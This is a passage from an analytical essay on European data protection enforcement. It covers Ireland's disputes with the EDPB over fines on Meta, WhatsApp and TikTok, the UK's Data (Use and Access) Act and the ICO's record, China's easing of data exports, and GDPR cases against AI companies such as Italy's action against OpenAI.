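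The other authorities then had four weeks to send "relevant and reasoned" objections. An authority that doesn't object in that time is treated as agreeing. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft and circulates it again. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a case about Microsoft's deletion of a user's files in which the DPC did this, and every authority accepted the second version. In the Facebook case, the DPC rejected the main objections, so it had to refer them to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Board rules only on the points in dispute. It needs a two-thirds majority, or a simple majority if it has failed to reach two-thirds within two months.

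On 5 December 2022 the Board decided that Facebook could not rely on a contract to justify this kind of advertising, and told the DPC to impose a much larger fine. In its final decision on 31 December, the DPC fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, where a complaint from Belgium had raised the same issue. Meta appealed to the Irish courts, and the appeal was still pending in April 2026.

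The Board had also told the DPC to investigate whether Meta's services used especially sensitive data, such as health information, for these purposes. The DPC sued the Board, arguing that it had no power to order new investigations. The EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025. Under that judgment, other authorities can object to what a lead authority left out of an investigation as well as to what it concluded. Without that power, a lenient lead authority could avoid an unwelcome finding by not investigating the question.

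### How other authorities raised Ireland's fines

The DPC investigated whether WhatsApp told people clearly how it used their data, including people who had never used WhatsApp but whose numbers were in its users' address books. The DPC proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. In July 2021 the Board required the DPC to find additional violations and increase the fine substantially, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, recounts. The final fine was €225 million.

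In a third case, the DPC proposed ordering Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but considered an additional fine disproportionate. The Board disagreed, and Meta received the largest GDPR fine so far.

| Case | Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information for users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, advertising (2022) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
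| Meta, transfers to the United States (2023) | No fine, but an order to stop transfers | €1.2 billion, and the order |

The Board's decisions in these three cases added about €1.55 billion to the fines, even measured from the top of each range the DPC had proposed. The comparison is a little unfair to the DPC in the transfers case, since an order to stop transfers could have cost Meta more than most fines. In the other two cases, the final fine was four to six times the maximum the DPC had proposed.

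In May 2023 The Irish Times (2023) reported that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, had found that the Board had overruled 75 percent of the DPC's decisions in EU-wide investigations. Ten days later an opinion column in The Irish Times (2023) pointed out that there had been only eight such cases. The only other regulator the Board had overruled was the French one, in a case about the hotel company Accor. Ireland leads on more of the big, contested cases than any other country, so it would have had more disputes even with an average regulator. But this doesn't explain why the Board's corrections raised the DPC's fines so much.

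The disputes have since stopped. Eight of the Board's nine binding decisions in earlier years involved the DPC, according to *EDPB 2024 Annual Report*, a summary by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. A later summary on the legal site Mondaq reports none in 2024 or 2025. During those two years the DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million, Meta €91 million and €251 million, and TikTok €530 million. The Board sees the lack of disputes as evidence of growing consensus. The DPC had probably also learned what other regulators would object to. If so, the Board's power to overrule a lead authority, which Dixon had criticised as a late political compromise, made Irish enforcement stricter even when the Board did not use it.

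### What the fine totals measure

DLA Piper's €7.1 billion covers only fines that regulators or the press have made public. The French figure may include fines under other privacy laws. The total also includes €746 million that Luxembourg imposed on Amazon in 2021, which a court annulled two months after the survey appeared. *Numbers and Figures* (2026), from the law firm CMS, counts €6.11 billion in 2,685 fines up to 1 March 2026. Amazon's fine probably accounts for most of the difference, because it is missing from CMS's list of the ten largest.

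National totals of fines are a poor guide to strictness. Spain had imposed 1,048 fines by CMS's count, far more than any other country, but most were small. Some countries publish fines of a few hundred euros, while others seem to publish only large ones. Sweden's regulator tends to begin with advice, a warning or a reprimand.

The amount collected is an even weaker measure of leniency. Ireland has collected only €20 million, or 0.5 percent of its total fines, because companies pay nothing while they appeal. The DPC told The Irish Times that it considered none of the fines uncollectable and that many of them depended on the WhatsApp case (*Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*).

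WhatsApp challenged its fine in the Irish courts and the Board's decision in the EU courts. The General Court refused to hear the EU case because it considered the Board's decision only a preparatory step towards the Irish decision. In February 2026 the EU's highest court overturned that ruling and sent the case back (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). By then the fine was four and a half years old, and the EU courts had dealt only with whether WhatsApp could sue.

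In the Amazon case, a court annulled the fine but upheld most of the regulator's findings. The case began with a complaint in France about targeted advertising, according to Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine. Amazon relied on legitimate interest, the GDPR ground that lets a company use data without consent if its interest outweighs the person's rights. On 12 March 2026 Luxembourg's Administrative Court agreed with the regulator that this ground did not justify the advertising, and that Amazon had informed its customers inadequately. It annulled the fine because the EU's highest court had clarified, after the regulator's decision, when authorities may fine a company. The regulator now has to consider whether Amazon was at least negligent.

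Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) presented the judgment as a victory for the company. The Luxembourg regulator, CNPD (2026), said the judgment confirmed its main findings and that Amazon had already changed its practices to comply with the regulator's order. Both accounts are fair, because Amazon owes nothing for now but the court ruled against it on the legal basis for its advertising. The regulator could also fine it again.

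TikTok is appealing against two fines from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC): €345 million in 2023 over its treatment of children's data, and €530 million in April 2025 over access to Europeans' data by staff in China. In the second case, the DPC found that TikTok had failed to show that the data had protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, the standard from the first Schrems judgment. It gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers. TikTok had told the inquiry that it did not store European data in China, but in February 2025 it discovered that it had stored some there. The DPC opened a second inquiry that July. Strict data protection also serves national security in this case, since the worry was partly that Chinese authorities could obtain the data.

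### What happens to ordinary complaints

Almost none of the complaints that reach Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) end in a fine. The DPC logged 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45 percent more than the year before, and noted that many complainants were using AI tools to write to it. Many of the new cases were requests for advice, and the DPC sent 3,385 on to its complaint-handling process. It concluded 2,569 complaints that year, some of them from earlier years. It fined four organisations, and TikTok's fine made up 99.9 percent of the total amount.

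A common outcome is an "amicable resolution", in which the company gives the person what they asked for and the complaint ends. The DPC notified other authorities of 163 such resolutions in cross-border cases in 2025, up from 115. An amicable resolution suits someone who just wants a copy of their data, but it's less useful when the company treats millions of other people the same way, because the DPC makes no finding that the company broke the law. The DPC also issues reprimands, as it did that year to Microsoft and Yahoo over single complaints. It formally rejected or dismissed only 53 cases.

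noyb criticised regulators across the EU because only 1.3 percent of their cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB statistics expose weak EU GDPR enforcement* (2025). The percentage is weak evidence of leniency. In Ireland 42 percent of GDPR complaints in 2025 were about access to personal data, and the DPC found that most of these grew out of something else, such as a quarrel with an employer or poor customer service. Dixon has mentioned golf club members who wanted security camera footage to settle fights over scores. Fining in more of these cases would not protect people much better. The more serious complaint is that regulators took four years or more over cases that affected almost everybody.

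### Did Ireland protect its technology companies?

The case against the DPC was strongest in the GDPR's first years. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, told the European Parliament that the DPC was the lead authority in 196 cases at the end of 2020 and had decided four. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC's Failure* (2021) collected criticism from other regulators. A former head of the Belgian authority said the DPC seemed to be "pulling out all the stops to avoid taking a decision" about Facebook. Seven national authorities objected to how the DPC handled a case against Twitter, which led to its first decision on a large technology company. The German, French, Spanish and Dutch authorities thought it had investigated the wrong part of the company.

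ICCL also reported that the EU's highest court had accused the DPC of "persistent administrative inertia", but the phrase came from an Advocate General's non-binding opinion. Gentile and Lynskey note that the Advocate General wanted any conclusion about the GDPR's enforcement to rest on facts and robust arguments. They add that there were no reliable figures for comparing regulators.

These critics had good evidence that the DPC was slow and that its fellow regulators wanted stricter decisions, but much less evidence of why the DPC acted as it did. EDRi's *Why Ireland is the Achilles heel of the EU's fightback*, an opinion article, argues that lenient regulation attracted technology companies to Ireland much as low taxes did. Ireland certainly had a motive for leniency, but no public document or testimony shows a minister or company asking the DPC to spare a firm for the sake of jobs, and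 none of the known decisions relied on such an argument.

At an event in Dublin in June 2025, Dixon said that no government department or other public body had ever put pressure on her over how she ran investigations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU data meetings sometimes ‘politicised’* (2025). She said she had often felt more pressure when investigating the government itself. She also recalled "extremely unpleasant" meetings at which other regulators brought up Ireland's tax regime alongside its data protection. Her denial deserves some weight, because she was the only commissioner for most of the period and would have known about direct pressure. But it doesn't address whether officials were cautious without being asked, because they knew what their country depends on.

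Dixon also cited recent academic research as evidence that Ireland had been no softer than other countries. The Law Society's account doesn't name the research, so her claim is hard to assess. Other academic work gives her only partial support. Gentile and Lynskey blame the design of the one-stop-shop as well as lenient national regulators. They describe that leniency as both a symptom and a cause of the system's failings, but they do not find that Ireland was as strict as other countries. Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste, two Dublin academics, note in *El papel de la Data Protection Commission de Irlanda* (2025) that the Board often demanded stricter measures than the DPC had proposed. They also see a tension between the regulator's job and Ireland's economic environment.

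Several other explanations fit parts of the record. The GDPR did not set detailed procedures for cross-border cases, and national laws differed on basics such as what counted as a draft decision and which groups could complain on someone else's behalf. In the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026), Dixon says this produced disputes "at every single step" of the early cases. Companies contested which of their offices was the main establishment. These problems account for much of the delay, but they can't explain why the proposed fine was €36 million in a case where the Board's decision led to one of €210 million.

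Lack of money also slowed the DPC down. It had 27 staff when Dixon took over in 2014. For 2020 the government gave it €16.9 million, and the increase was less than a third of what it had asked for, according to an AFP report in SecurityWeek. Underfunding was the clearest way the Irish government limited enforcement. It isn't clear that the government did so to help technology companies, since it had neglected the office long before the GDPR gave it power over them. The DPC also grew to 295 staff and €29.12 million by 2025, and the government probably would not have kept expanding it while it was fining foreign investors if the aim had been to protect them.

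Companies with large legal budgets can delay a case before the regulator has decided it. In 2018 a man complained that Facebook would not give him the data it held about him in an internal database called Hive. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) eventually drafted a decision with fines of up to €430 million, and Meta went to court to stop it, arguing that the DPC had unlawfully turned one person's complaint into an inquiry about the whole system. The High Court rejected the challenge in May 2026, eight years after the complaint, when the DPC still had only a draft (Law Society of Ireland, *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails*, 2026). A regulator that expects such challenges has a reason to keep its findings narrow and its fines modest, because they are easier to defend.

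Habit may also help explain the pattern of Irish fines. Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste point out that before 2018 the Irish regulator could not impose heavy penalties and had to rely on alternatives such as amicable settlements. That history could have led the DPC to propose low fines at first and higher ones later. Economic protectionism also explains the low early proposals, but it fits the later fines less well, because Ireland depended on these companies just as much in 2024 as in 2021. It also fits Luxembourg poorly, since Amazon was a major employer there when the regulator gave it what was then the largest GDPR fine.

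The early draft decisions of Ireland's Data Protection Commission were too lenient, at least by the standard that most other data protection authorities applied. Economic dependence may have contributed, but procedure, funding, litigation and habit could together have produced the same record without it.

ICCL also made an economic argument for stricter enforcement. It warned the Irish parliament in 2021 that if the DPC remained slow, other authorities would bypass it and Ireland would lose jobs and its place as a centre of digital regulation. Italy's authority had just used an emergency power to restrict TikTok without waiting for the DPC. ICCL recommended two additional commissioners, and the DPC has had three commissioners since October 2025. The economic argument may not be what persuaded the government, but a country that hosts these companies has a commercial interest in a regulator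 that the rest of Europe trusts.

### Whether enforcement changed what companies did

The best evidence on this comes from cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to a website to accept tracking. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of 11,364 popular websites in 30 countries to trace how banners changed. Because refusing should be as easy as accepting, it checked whether banners had an option to reject tracking. Among the 2,479 sites that had a detectable banner throughout, the share with options both to accept and to reject rose from 2.94 percent in September 2018 to 30.66 percent in September 2024.

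Dimova and colleagues then compared 23 countries. Compliance was higher where the regulator had brought more cookie cases, with a correlation of 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with whether the regulator had published guidance was stronger, at 0.62. These figures do not prove that regulators caused the improvement, since a country where people care about privacy may have both an active regulator and more compliant websites. Denmark had the highest compliance in 2024, at 61 percent, with no recorded cookie fines. Slovakia reached 43 percent with no recorded cases or guidance, perhaps because of what regulators did elsewhere.

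France is a better test because the changes there followed particular events. The French regulator published a recommendation on cookies in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply. Compliance did not visibly jump at either date. On 31 December 2021, the regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. By March 2022, 16 percent more of the French sites offered a way to refuse, and a further 22 percent did so by September. Google also changed its banner across the EU. The guidance may have told sites how to comply, but many did not do so until other companies received large fines.

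The study's software missed about half of the banners that people found by hand, and one of the researchers works for the French regulator, but the timing is still persuasive. The French regulator could also fine both companies itself, without going through Ireland, because the one-stop-shop doesn't cover the EU's separate rules on cookies.

Campaigners got some websites to fix their cookie banners without any fine. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb sent complaints to 500 websites that used banners from the company OneTrust, and warned that it would take them to regulators. By August the sites had fixed 42 percent of the problems, by noyb's count.

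In cases that did go through the one-stop-shop, changes came later and were sometimes only partial. Amazon complied with Luxembourg's order while still contesting the fine. In 2023, five years after noyb's complaint, Meta had to stop using a contract as the legal justification for its advertising. It switched to legitimate interest, then began offering Europeans a choice between accepting tracking and paying for a version without advertisements, so it kept tracking the people who didn't pay. Dixon has said that orders to comply are at least as important as fines, and these two cases support her.

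### Deadlines and a central enforcer

The procedural regulation that the EU adopted in November 2025 addresses some of Dixon's complaints. An authority that receives a cross-border complaint must pass it to the presumed lead authority within six weeks, according to a guide on Mondaq. Investigations should take no longer than 15 months, with exceptions for complex cases. Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's three commissioners, said at a conference that there was a "question mark" over these limits because meeting them might take many more staff, IAPP reported.

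A deadline helps if cases are slow because nobody has to hurry. If they are slow because the regulator has too few investigators, it may meet the deadline by settling more complaints or investigating each one less thoroughly. The exception for complex cases will also probably apply to the largest companies, whose cases have caused most of the dissatisfaction. The regulation also does not shorten appeals.

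Some lawyers want to take the biggest cases away from national authorities. One academic proposal would create an EU authority for cases that affect people throughout the Union. Simpler cases, such as a Hungarian pizzeria sending unwanted advertising to Austrian customers, would stay with the one-stop-shop. Large companies could then no longer choose their regulator by choosing where to put their headquarters. Herke Kranenborg, a European Commission lawyer speaking in a personal capacity, supported the general idea in May 2026.

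The objections that ruled out a central agency when the Commission drafted the GDPR still apply. The case for centralising enforcement has also weakened, because the Irish regulator and its counterparts have gone two years without an open dispute. Long delays remain, but a central authority would face the same companies and lawyers.

### American tariff threats

President Trump has tried to discourage European fines through trade policy. In February 2025 he signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or regulations unfairly burdened American companies. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law that September, he threatened a trade investigation that could lead to further tariffs. The threats mostly concerned competition law, digital taxes and newer rules for online platforms. But American companies have also paid, or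 are contesting, most of the largest GDPR fines.

The DPC's record so far gives little sign that the threats deterred it. Its list of fines, updated on 20 April 2026, shows none against an American company after December 2024, the month before Trump returned to office. The only large fine since then was on Chinese-owned TikTok. But the DPC had also gone 16 months without fining an American company between May 2023 and September 2024, when nobody was threatening tariffs over its fines. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into X, Elon Musk's social network, over the use of Europeans' data to train AI, and it kept defending its €430 million draft against Meta in court.

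A tariff threat can affect Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) only indirectly, through Irish ministers, who are not allowed to give it instructions. The European Commission is more exposed because it negotiates the EU's trade agreements and also decides competition fines. If the EU created a central data protection enforcer inside the European Commission, the same institution would be fining American companies and negotiating tariffs with their government.

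## Britain's changes to data protection for growth, 2021–2026

Britain left the EU's single market at the end of 2020 but kept the GDPR as domestic law, under the name UK GDPR. Parliament could now change it without other countries' agreement, and ministers said they wanted to do so to make the economy grow. Although these conditions favoured the competitiveness argument, it took nearly four years and three bills to pass a law, and the result was much milder than the first proposals.

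### Three bills

The government published a consultation called "Data: a new direction" in September 2021. Among other things, it suggested charging people for copies of their own data and abolishing Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made entirely by computer. Ministers dropped both ideas in June 2022, after most respondents opposed them.

The first bill followed in July 2022. Ministers paused it to consult business leaders and data experts, according to Clifford Chance's *UK data reform* (2025). They introduced a revised bill in March 2023, which lapsed when the prime minister called an election the next year. The new Labour government introduced its own bill on 23 October 2024, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025, according to CMS's *New Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduces significant changes*.

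Labour kept many of the Conservatives' measures but dropped the ones that would have cut the most paperwork. The Conservatives had wanted to exempt companies from keeping records on low-risk uses of data and to let them refuse more requests from people to see their own data. *The Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), an opinion from the Regulatory Policy Committee, the independent body that checks official cost estimates, notes that these two changes accounted for most of the earlier bill's estimated savings for business. The government said it had dropped them because of "implicit costs and policy risks", and the committee asked it to explain what those were.

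### What the Act permits

The Act lists "recognised" legitimate interests, for which private organisations no longer have to weigh their own interest against the rights of the people whose data they use. The list includes preventing crime, protecting vulnerable people, responding to emergencies and safeguarding national security, but not advertising. A shop that gives the police a suspected thief's photograph now only has to show that sharing it is necessary. Most sharing of this kind was already lawful, so the change matters mainly in cases where the suspect's rights would have outweighed the shop's interest. Ministers can add purposes to the list with Parliament's approval.

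The change to automated decisions goes further. Article 22 barred organisations from leaving a significant decision, such as refusing someone a loan or a job, entirely to a computer unless a contract made it necessary, the law authorised it or the person explicitly agreed. The Act lifts this bar except where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. An employer can now let software reject job applicants without their consent, but must tell them and let them argue their case, ask for a human to step in and contest the result. This erodes applicants' protection, though the safeguards limit the erosion. Their protection now comes mostly after the decision instead of before it, if they notice and complain.

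The research provisions mostly clarify the law. The Act specifies that scientific research can be commercial, and that people can consent to a broad area of research when nobody yet knows the exact project. The GDPR's preamble already supported both points. The one new permission lets an organisation that collected data directly from people reuse it for research without telling them, if telling them would take disproportionate effort.

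The Act also changed who runs the regulator. Until 30 September 2026, one person, the Information Commissioner, held all the legal powers of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). A board now holds them, under the name Information Commission. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) describes the regulator's role and powers as unchanged. Ministers appoint the board's non-executive members, but they also chose the commissioner under the old system. The Conservative bills would have let ministers set the regulator's strategic priorities. Open Rights Group's *ICO Alternative Annual Report 2023-24*, which is highly critical of the ICO, acknowledges that Labour removed proposals to make the regulator "beholden to ministers".

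Some of the Act is stricter than the old law. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on cookies and marketing calls rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, and the regulator can now compel witnesses to attend interviews. However, websites no longer need consent for certain cookies, such as those that count visitors.

### How the government reached £10 billion

Ministers claimed the bill could add up to £10 billion to the economy over ten years, according to The Record's *UK proposes new data protection regime, hopes for £10 billion economic boost*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's final impact assessment, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), estimates a net benefit of £10.6 billion, with a range of £3.2 billion to £20.1 billion.

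Very little of this comes from loosening data protection. Most of the total comes from digital identity services, which the Act also covers and which could speed up house purchases and travel bookings. The Act also creates a digital map of buried pipes and cables. In the version that the Regulatory Policy Committee checked, the map accounted for £189 million of the £209 million that businesses would save directly each year.

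The department expected the changes to data protection and cookie rules to save businesses £31.8 million a year in compliance costs, more than half of it from the cookie rules. It expected another £35.8 million a year from higher productivity. Together, these two sums are about 4 percent of the Act's average annual benefits.

Even these small figures depend on guesses. To calculate the saving from recognised legitimate interests, the department estimated that the affected firms spent £37.9 million a year on legal advice. It assumed that a quarter of this advice concerned questions the Act would settle, and that this part would cost a quarter less, saving about £2.4 million. The department acknowledged that it lacked evidence for these assumptions and tested others. It also assumed that every firm already complied fully with the law, but firms that had been ignoring a rule would save nothing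 from its removal.

To estimate the effect on productivity, the department used a business survey to look for firms that the law had held back. It estimated that 5,678 businesses used AI, found the GDPR unclear and had been unable to launch a new or improved product as a result. It assumed that one in ten of them would use more data after the reform. Similar estimates for the other changes brought the total expected to use more data to about 1,100 firms nationwide. The department then applied academic findings on data and productivity, including one that firms making much heavier use of online data were 8 percent more productive. That finding is a correlation, and it may arise because well-managed firms both use more data and are more productive.

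The assessment describes its own weaknesses, and its assumptions may well be too cautious. But the government wanted to show that data protection was holding back growth, and it found only about £68 million a year in gains from these changes.

### Whether the regulator became more lenient

Under the Act, the regulator's main objective is to secure appropriate protection for personal data and promote public trust. It must also consider, among other things, the promotion of innovation and competition, as Clifford Chance notes. An earlier statute already required regulators to consider economic growth. A regulator that cannot pursue every breach could use these duties to decide which ones to leave alone, though the duties don't excuse anyone from obeying the law.

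Formal enforcement was already rare before the Act passed. In the year to March 2025, the ICO imposed two fines under the UK GDPR, according to SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), and closed other cases with non-binding reprimands. It issued no enforcement notices, which are binding orders to comply. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, called this "a severe and serious weakening" of regulation.

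The following year, by contrast, the ICO issued eight fines, including £14.47 million for Reddit over children's data and £14 million for the outsourcing company Capita over a cyber-attack (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, *The ICO at a turning point*). Including fines for nuisance marketing, the total was £33.8 million, of which £18.3 million is under appeal (MLex, *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026*, 2026).

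| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR fines | 2 (£3.8 million) | 8 (£32.4 million) |
| UK GDPR enforcement notices | 0 | 2 |
| Data protection complaints received | Nearly 40,000 | 76,743 |
| Complaints answered within six months | 98.4% | 69.5% |

The ICO seems to have pursued a few large cases and handled nearly everything else informally. In 2025/26 it opened a formal investigation into only 2 percent of the data breaches organisations reported. It argues that the number of fines is a poor measure of success, and that a regulator should aim to change behaviour and prevent harm. It also attributes the rise in complaints to greater public awareness.

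In a November 2025 letter, more than 70 organisations and experts asked a parliamentary committee to investigate a "collapse in enforcement activity" at the ICO (Open Rights Group, *Information Commissioner's Performance*, 2025). Their main example was a Ministry of Defence leak that exposed about 19,000 Afghans seeking refuge in Britain. The ICO did not formally investigate the leak and called it a "one-off occurrence". The Record reported that the BBC then obtained documents showing 49 breaches at the ministry in four years.

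Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* adds that the regulator took "regulatory action" in just one of 25,582 complaints in 2024. That figure alone is weak evidence of lax enforcement, since many complaints in Britain, as in Ireland, are too minor to deserve a penalty. The critics' letter makes a stronger objection to the ICO's policy of rarely fining public bodies. The ICO's own review found that the average number of reported breaches rose by 11 percent after it adopted the policy. Some of that rise could be because public bodies became more willing to report breaches once they no longer feared a fine, but it doesn't support the ICO's claim that a gentle approach prevents harm.

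The growth argument explains only part of this leniency. The ICO began sparing public bodies in 2022 on the grounds that fines take money from public services, a reason unrelated to business. The new duties can't explain the weak year to March 2025 either, because Parliament had not yet passed them, and the fines grew afterwards. Lack of money is also a weaker explanation than it was in Ireland. The ICO had about a thousand staff, and the government raised the fees that fund it by about 30 percent in February 2025. It has still struggled with the surge in complaints. In June 2026 campaigners threatened to sue over a new system for sorting complaints, which they compared to a "digital bin", according to Computer Weekly.

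The growth argument had its clearest effect on online advertising. In January 2025 the commissioner, John Edwards, responded to ministers' request for ideas to promote growth by offering, among other things, to make it easier to show advertisements that intrude less on privacy. That July the ICO consulted on which low-risk forms of advertising it could allow without enforcing the consent requirement. In their letter, the critics accuse the ICO of treating its duty to promote growth as "grounds to tolerate non-compliance". Ministers had raised growth with the ICO before it made the proposal, and the ICO relied on that argument. But the proposal was public and limited to one kind of activity, so it is not evidence that the ICO generally spares companies from enforcement for the sake of growth.

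Edwards resigned in June 2026 after admitting to "inappropriate" humour (Stan, 2026, *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first*). Nothing links his departure to enforcement policy. The government has since ordered an independent review of the regulator's culture, accountability and governance.

### How the EU limited the changes

In June 2021 the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for Britain, the approval it needed for personal data to keep flowing there freely from the EU. The Commission set the decision to expire after four years, partly because it expected British law to change. If it had lapsed, European companies would have needed standard contractual clauses or a similar mechanism to send data to Britain, and some would have taken their business elsewhere.

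The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that losing adequacy would cost a one-off £190 million to £460 million for new contracts, plus £210 million to £420 million a year in lost exports. It estimated the gain from looser data protection and cookie rules at about £68 million a year, and hoped for another £51 million to £100 million from easier transfers to the rest of the world. Even together, these gains are smaller than the lowest estimate for lost exports. The comparison is rough because lost revenue is not lost profit, and the department did not say how likely Britain was to lose adequacy. Still, protecting exports was a good commercial reason to stay close to the GDPR.

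Koutsias (2025), in *Privacy and Data Protection in the UK and in the EU*, goes further and calls adequacy "effectively a pre-requisite to trade" with the EU. That is too strong, because companies can use contracts instead, and the government forecast an extra cost rather than an end to trade.

The fear of losing adequacy probably made the Act milder. Labour introduced its bill eight months before the adequacy decision was due to expire and said it had designed the changes to preserve adequacy. But the change of government could also explain the dropped measures. Many companies had also already paid to comply with the GDPR, and those with European customers would have had to keep complying whatever Parliament decided. Exporters' worries about European data, which had led to Britain's first data protection law in 1984, helped to preserve its successor forty years later.

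The Commission extended the 2021 decision by six months so that it could study the new Act, then renewed it on 19 December 2025, finding British protection still "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. According to the European Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025), the new decision runs until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years. The European Data Protection Board had asked the Commission to closely monitor the regulator's new governance, ministers' new powers and the rules on automated decisions. The University of East Anglia's law school explains that these concerns did not prevent renewal.

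The threat of losing adequacy has probably restrained Parliament more than the regulator. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether a country's regulator works effectively, yet the Commission renewed Britain's adequacy four weeks after the critics' letter about a collapse in enforcement.

### China's easing of data exports in 2024

China also loosened its data rules for economic reasons, much faster than Britain. Companies had to pass a government security assessment, file a standard contract or obtain a certificate before sending almost any personal data abroad. Foreign firms complained, and foreign investment was falling. In August 2023 China's cabinet promised easier transfers as part of a plan to attract investors. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules the next month and put the final version into force on 22 March 2024. The new rules exempt transfers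 that a contract requires, such as those needed to book a foreign hotel, and many transfers of staff records. They also exempt most companies that export non-sensitive data about fewer than 100,000 people in a year.

The old restrictions had served state security as much as individual privacy, so lifting them was not simply a loss of protection for Chinese citizens. The government also kept its export controls on what it classes as "important data". The Cyberspace Administration, which the Communist Party directs, wrote the rules and enforces them. It did not need a vote in the legislature or a foreign regulator's approval to relax them, and it would not need either to tighten them again.

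## Privacy regulators and AI companies, 2023–2026

The EU did not amend the GDPR during the first years of generative AI, while Britain and China rewrote their data rules in the hope of economic growth. Privacy regulators had to apply a 2016 law to companies that were already training AI on Europeans' data. The companies and some politicians warned that strict enforcement would keep the technology out of Europe.

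### How the GDPR applies to AI training

Suppose Nodwell, the imaginary sleep-app company, copies ten million posts from public web forums to train a chatbot that gives advice on insomnia. In one post, a woman writing under her own name says that she stopped sleeping when she began taking lithium. Her post is public, but it is still personal data, so Nodwell needs one of the GDPR's legal grounds to use it. It can't realistically ask millions of strangers for consent, and it has no contract with them, so it has to rely on legitimate interest.

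The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a three-step test for this ground. Nodwell must name a lawful, specific and real interest, such as building a chatbot to help its users. It must then show that it needs these data and that no less intrusive method would work. Finally, the rights and interests of the people who wrote the posts must not outweigh Nodwell's interest. This last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, and someone who posted in 2011 could hardly have expected their post to be used to train a chatbot.

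The woman's post also reveals information about her health. The GDPR bans the use of health data and other sensitive information, with a few exceptions, such as when the person has clearly chosen to make it public. In 2023 the EU's highest court held, in a case about Meta, that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Read literally, the ruling would make it unlawful to use almost any large collection of web pages.

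People may object when a company relies on legitimate interest, and they may ask it to correct or erase their data. Nodwell can delete the post from its files, but training turns posts into millions of numerical settings inside the model, and nobody can simply look up which ones came from a given post. The EDPB accepted that personal data can remain "absorbed" in these settings and that outsiders can sometimes extract it. Nodwell could filter the chatbot's answers, but fully removing one person's data might require retraining the model. The woman can't object if she never learns that Nodwell copied her post.

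### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case on its own initiative after press reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop using the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there. OpenAI had no office in the EU, so it had no lead authority and any national regulator could act against it.

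Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the block hypocritical and said it could harm Italian business and innovation. On 11 April the Garante suspended the block on condition that OpenAI explain how it used people's data, let them object, stop relying on a contract as its legal ground for training, check users' ages, and run a publicity campaign in the Italian media. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given users a way to opt out of training, and added an age check, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April.

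Salvini made the economic argument before the block ended, so it could have influenced the decision. But OpenAI's changes are enough to explain why the Garante lifted the block, and the Garante was not lenient afterwards. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first under the GDPR for generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a legal ground before it started training, informed people properly, reported the bug to the Garante or run the required campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said the Garante's approach undermined Italy's AI ambitions.

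The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's appeal and annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026 on grounds of jurisdiction, unrelated to Italy's AI ambitions. In February 2024 the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have sent its unfinished case to Ireland, as the EDPB had advised in 2019 for such situations. The Garante had sent only the part about continuing breaches and kept the part about breaches that it considered finished. The court held that a regulator's authority can't depend on this distinction, because judges would have to examine the breaches before they knew who was allowed to rule on them.

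The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the ruling a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. That is true for the Garante unless a higher court overturns the judgment, but Ireland can still take up the same questions. The Garante was not alone in its view. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

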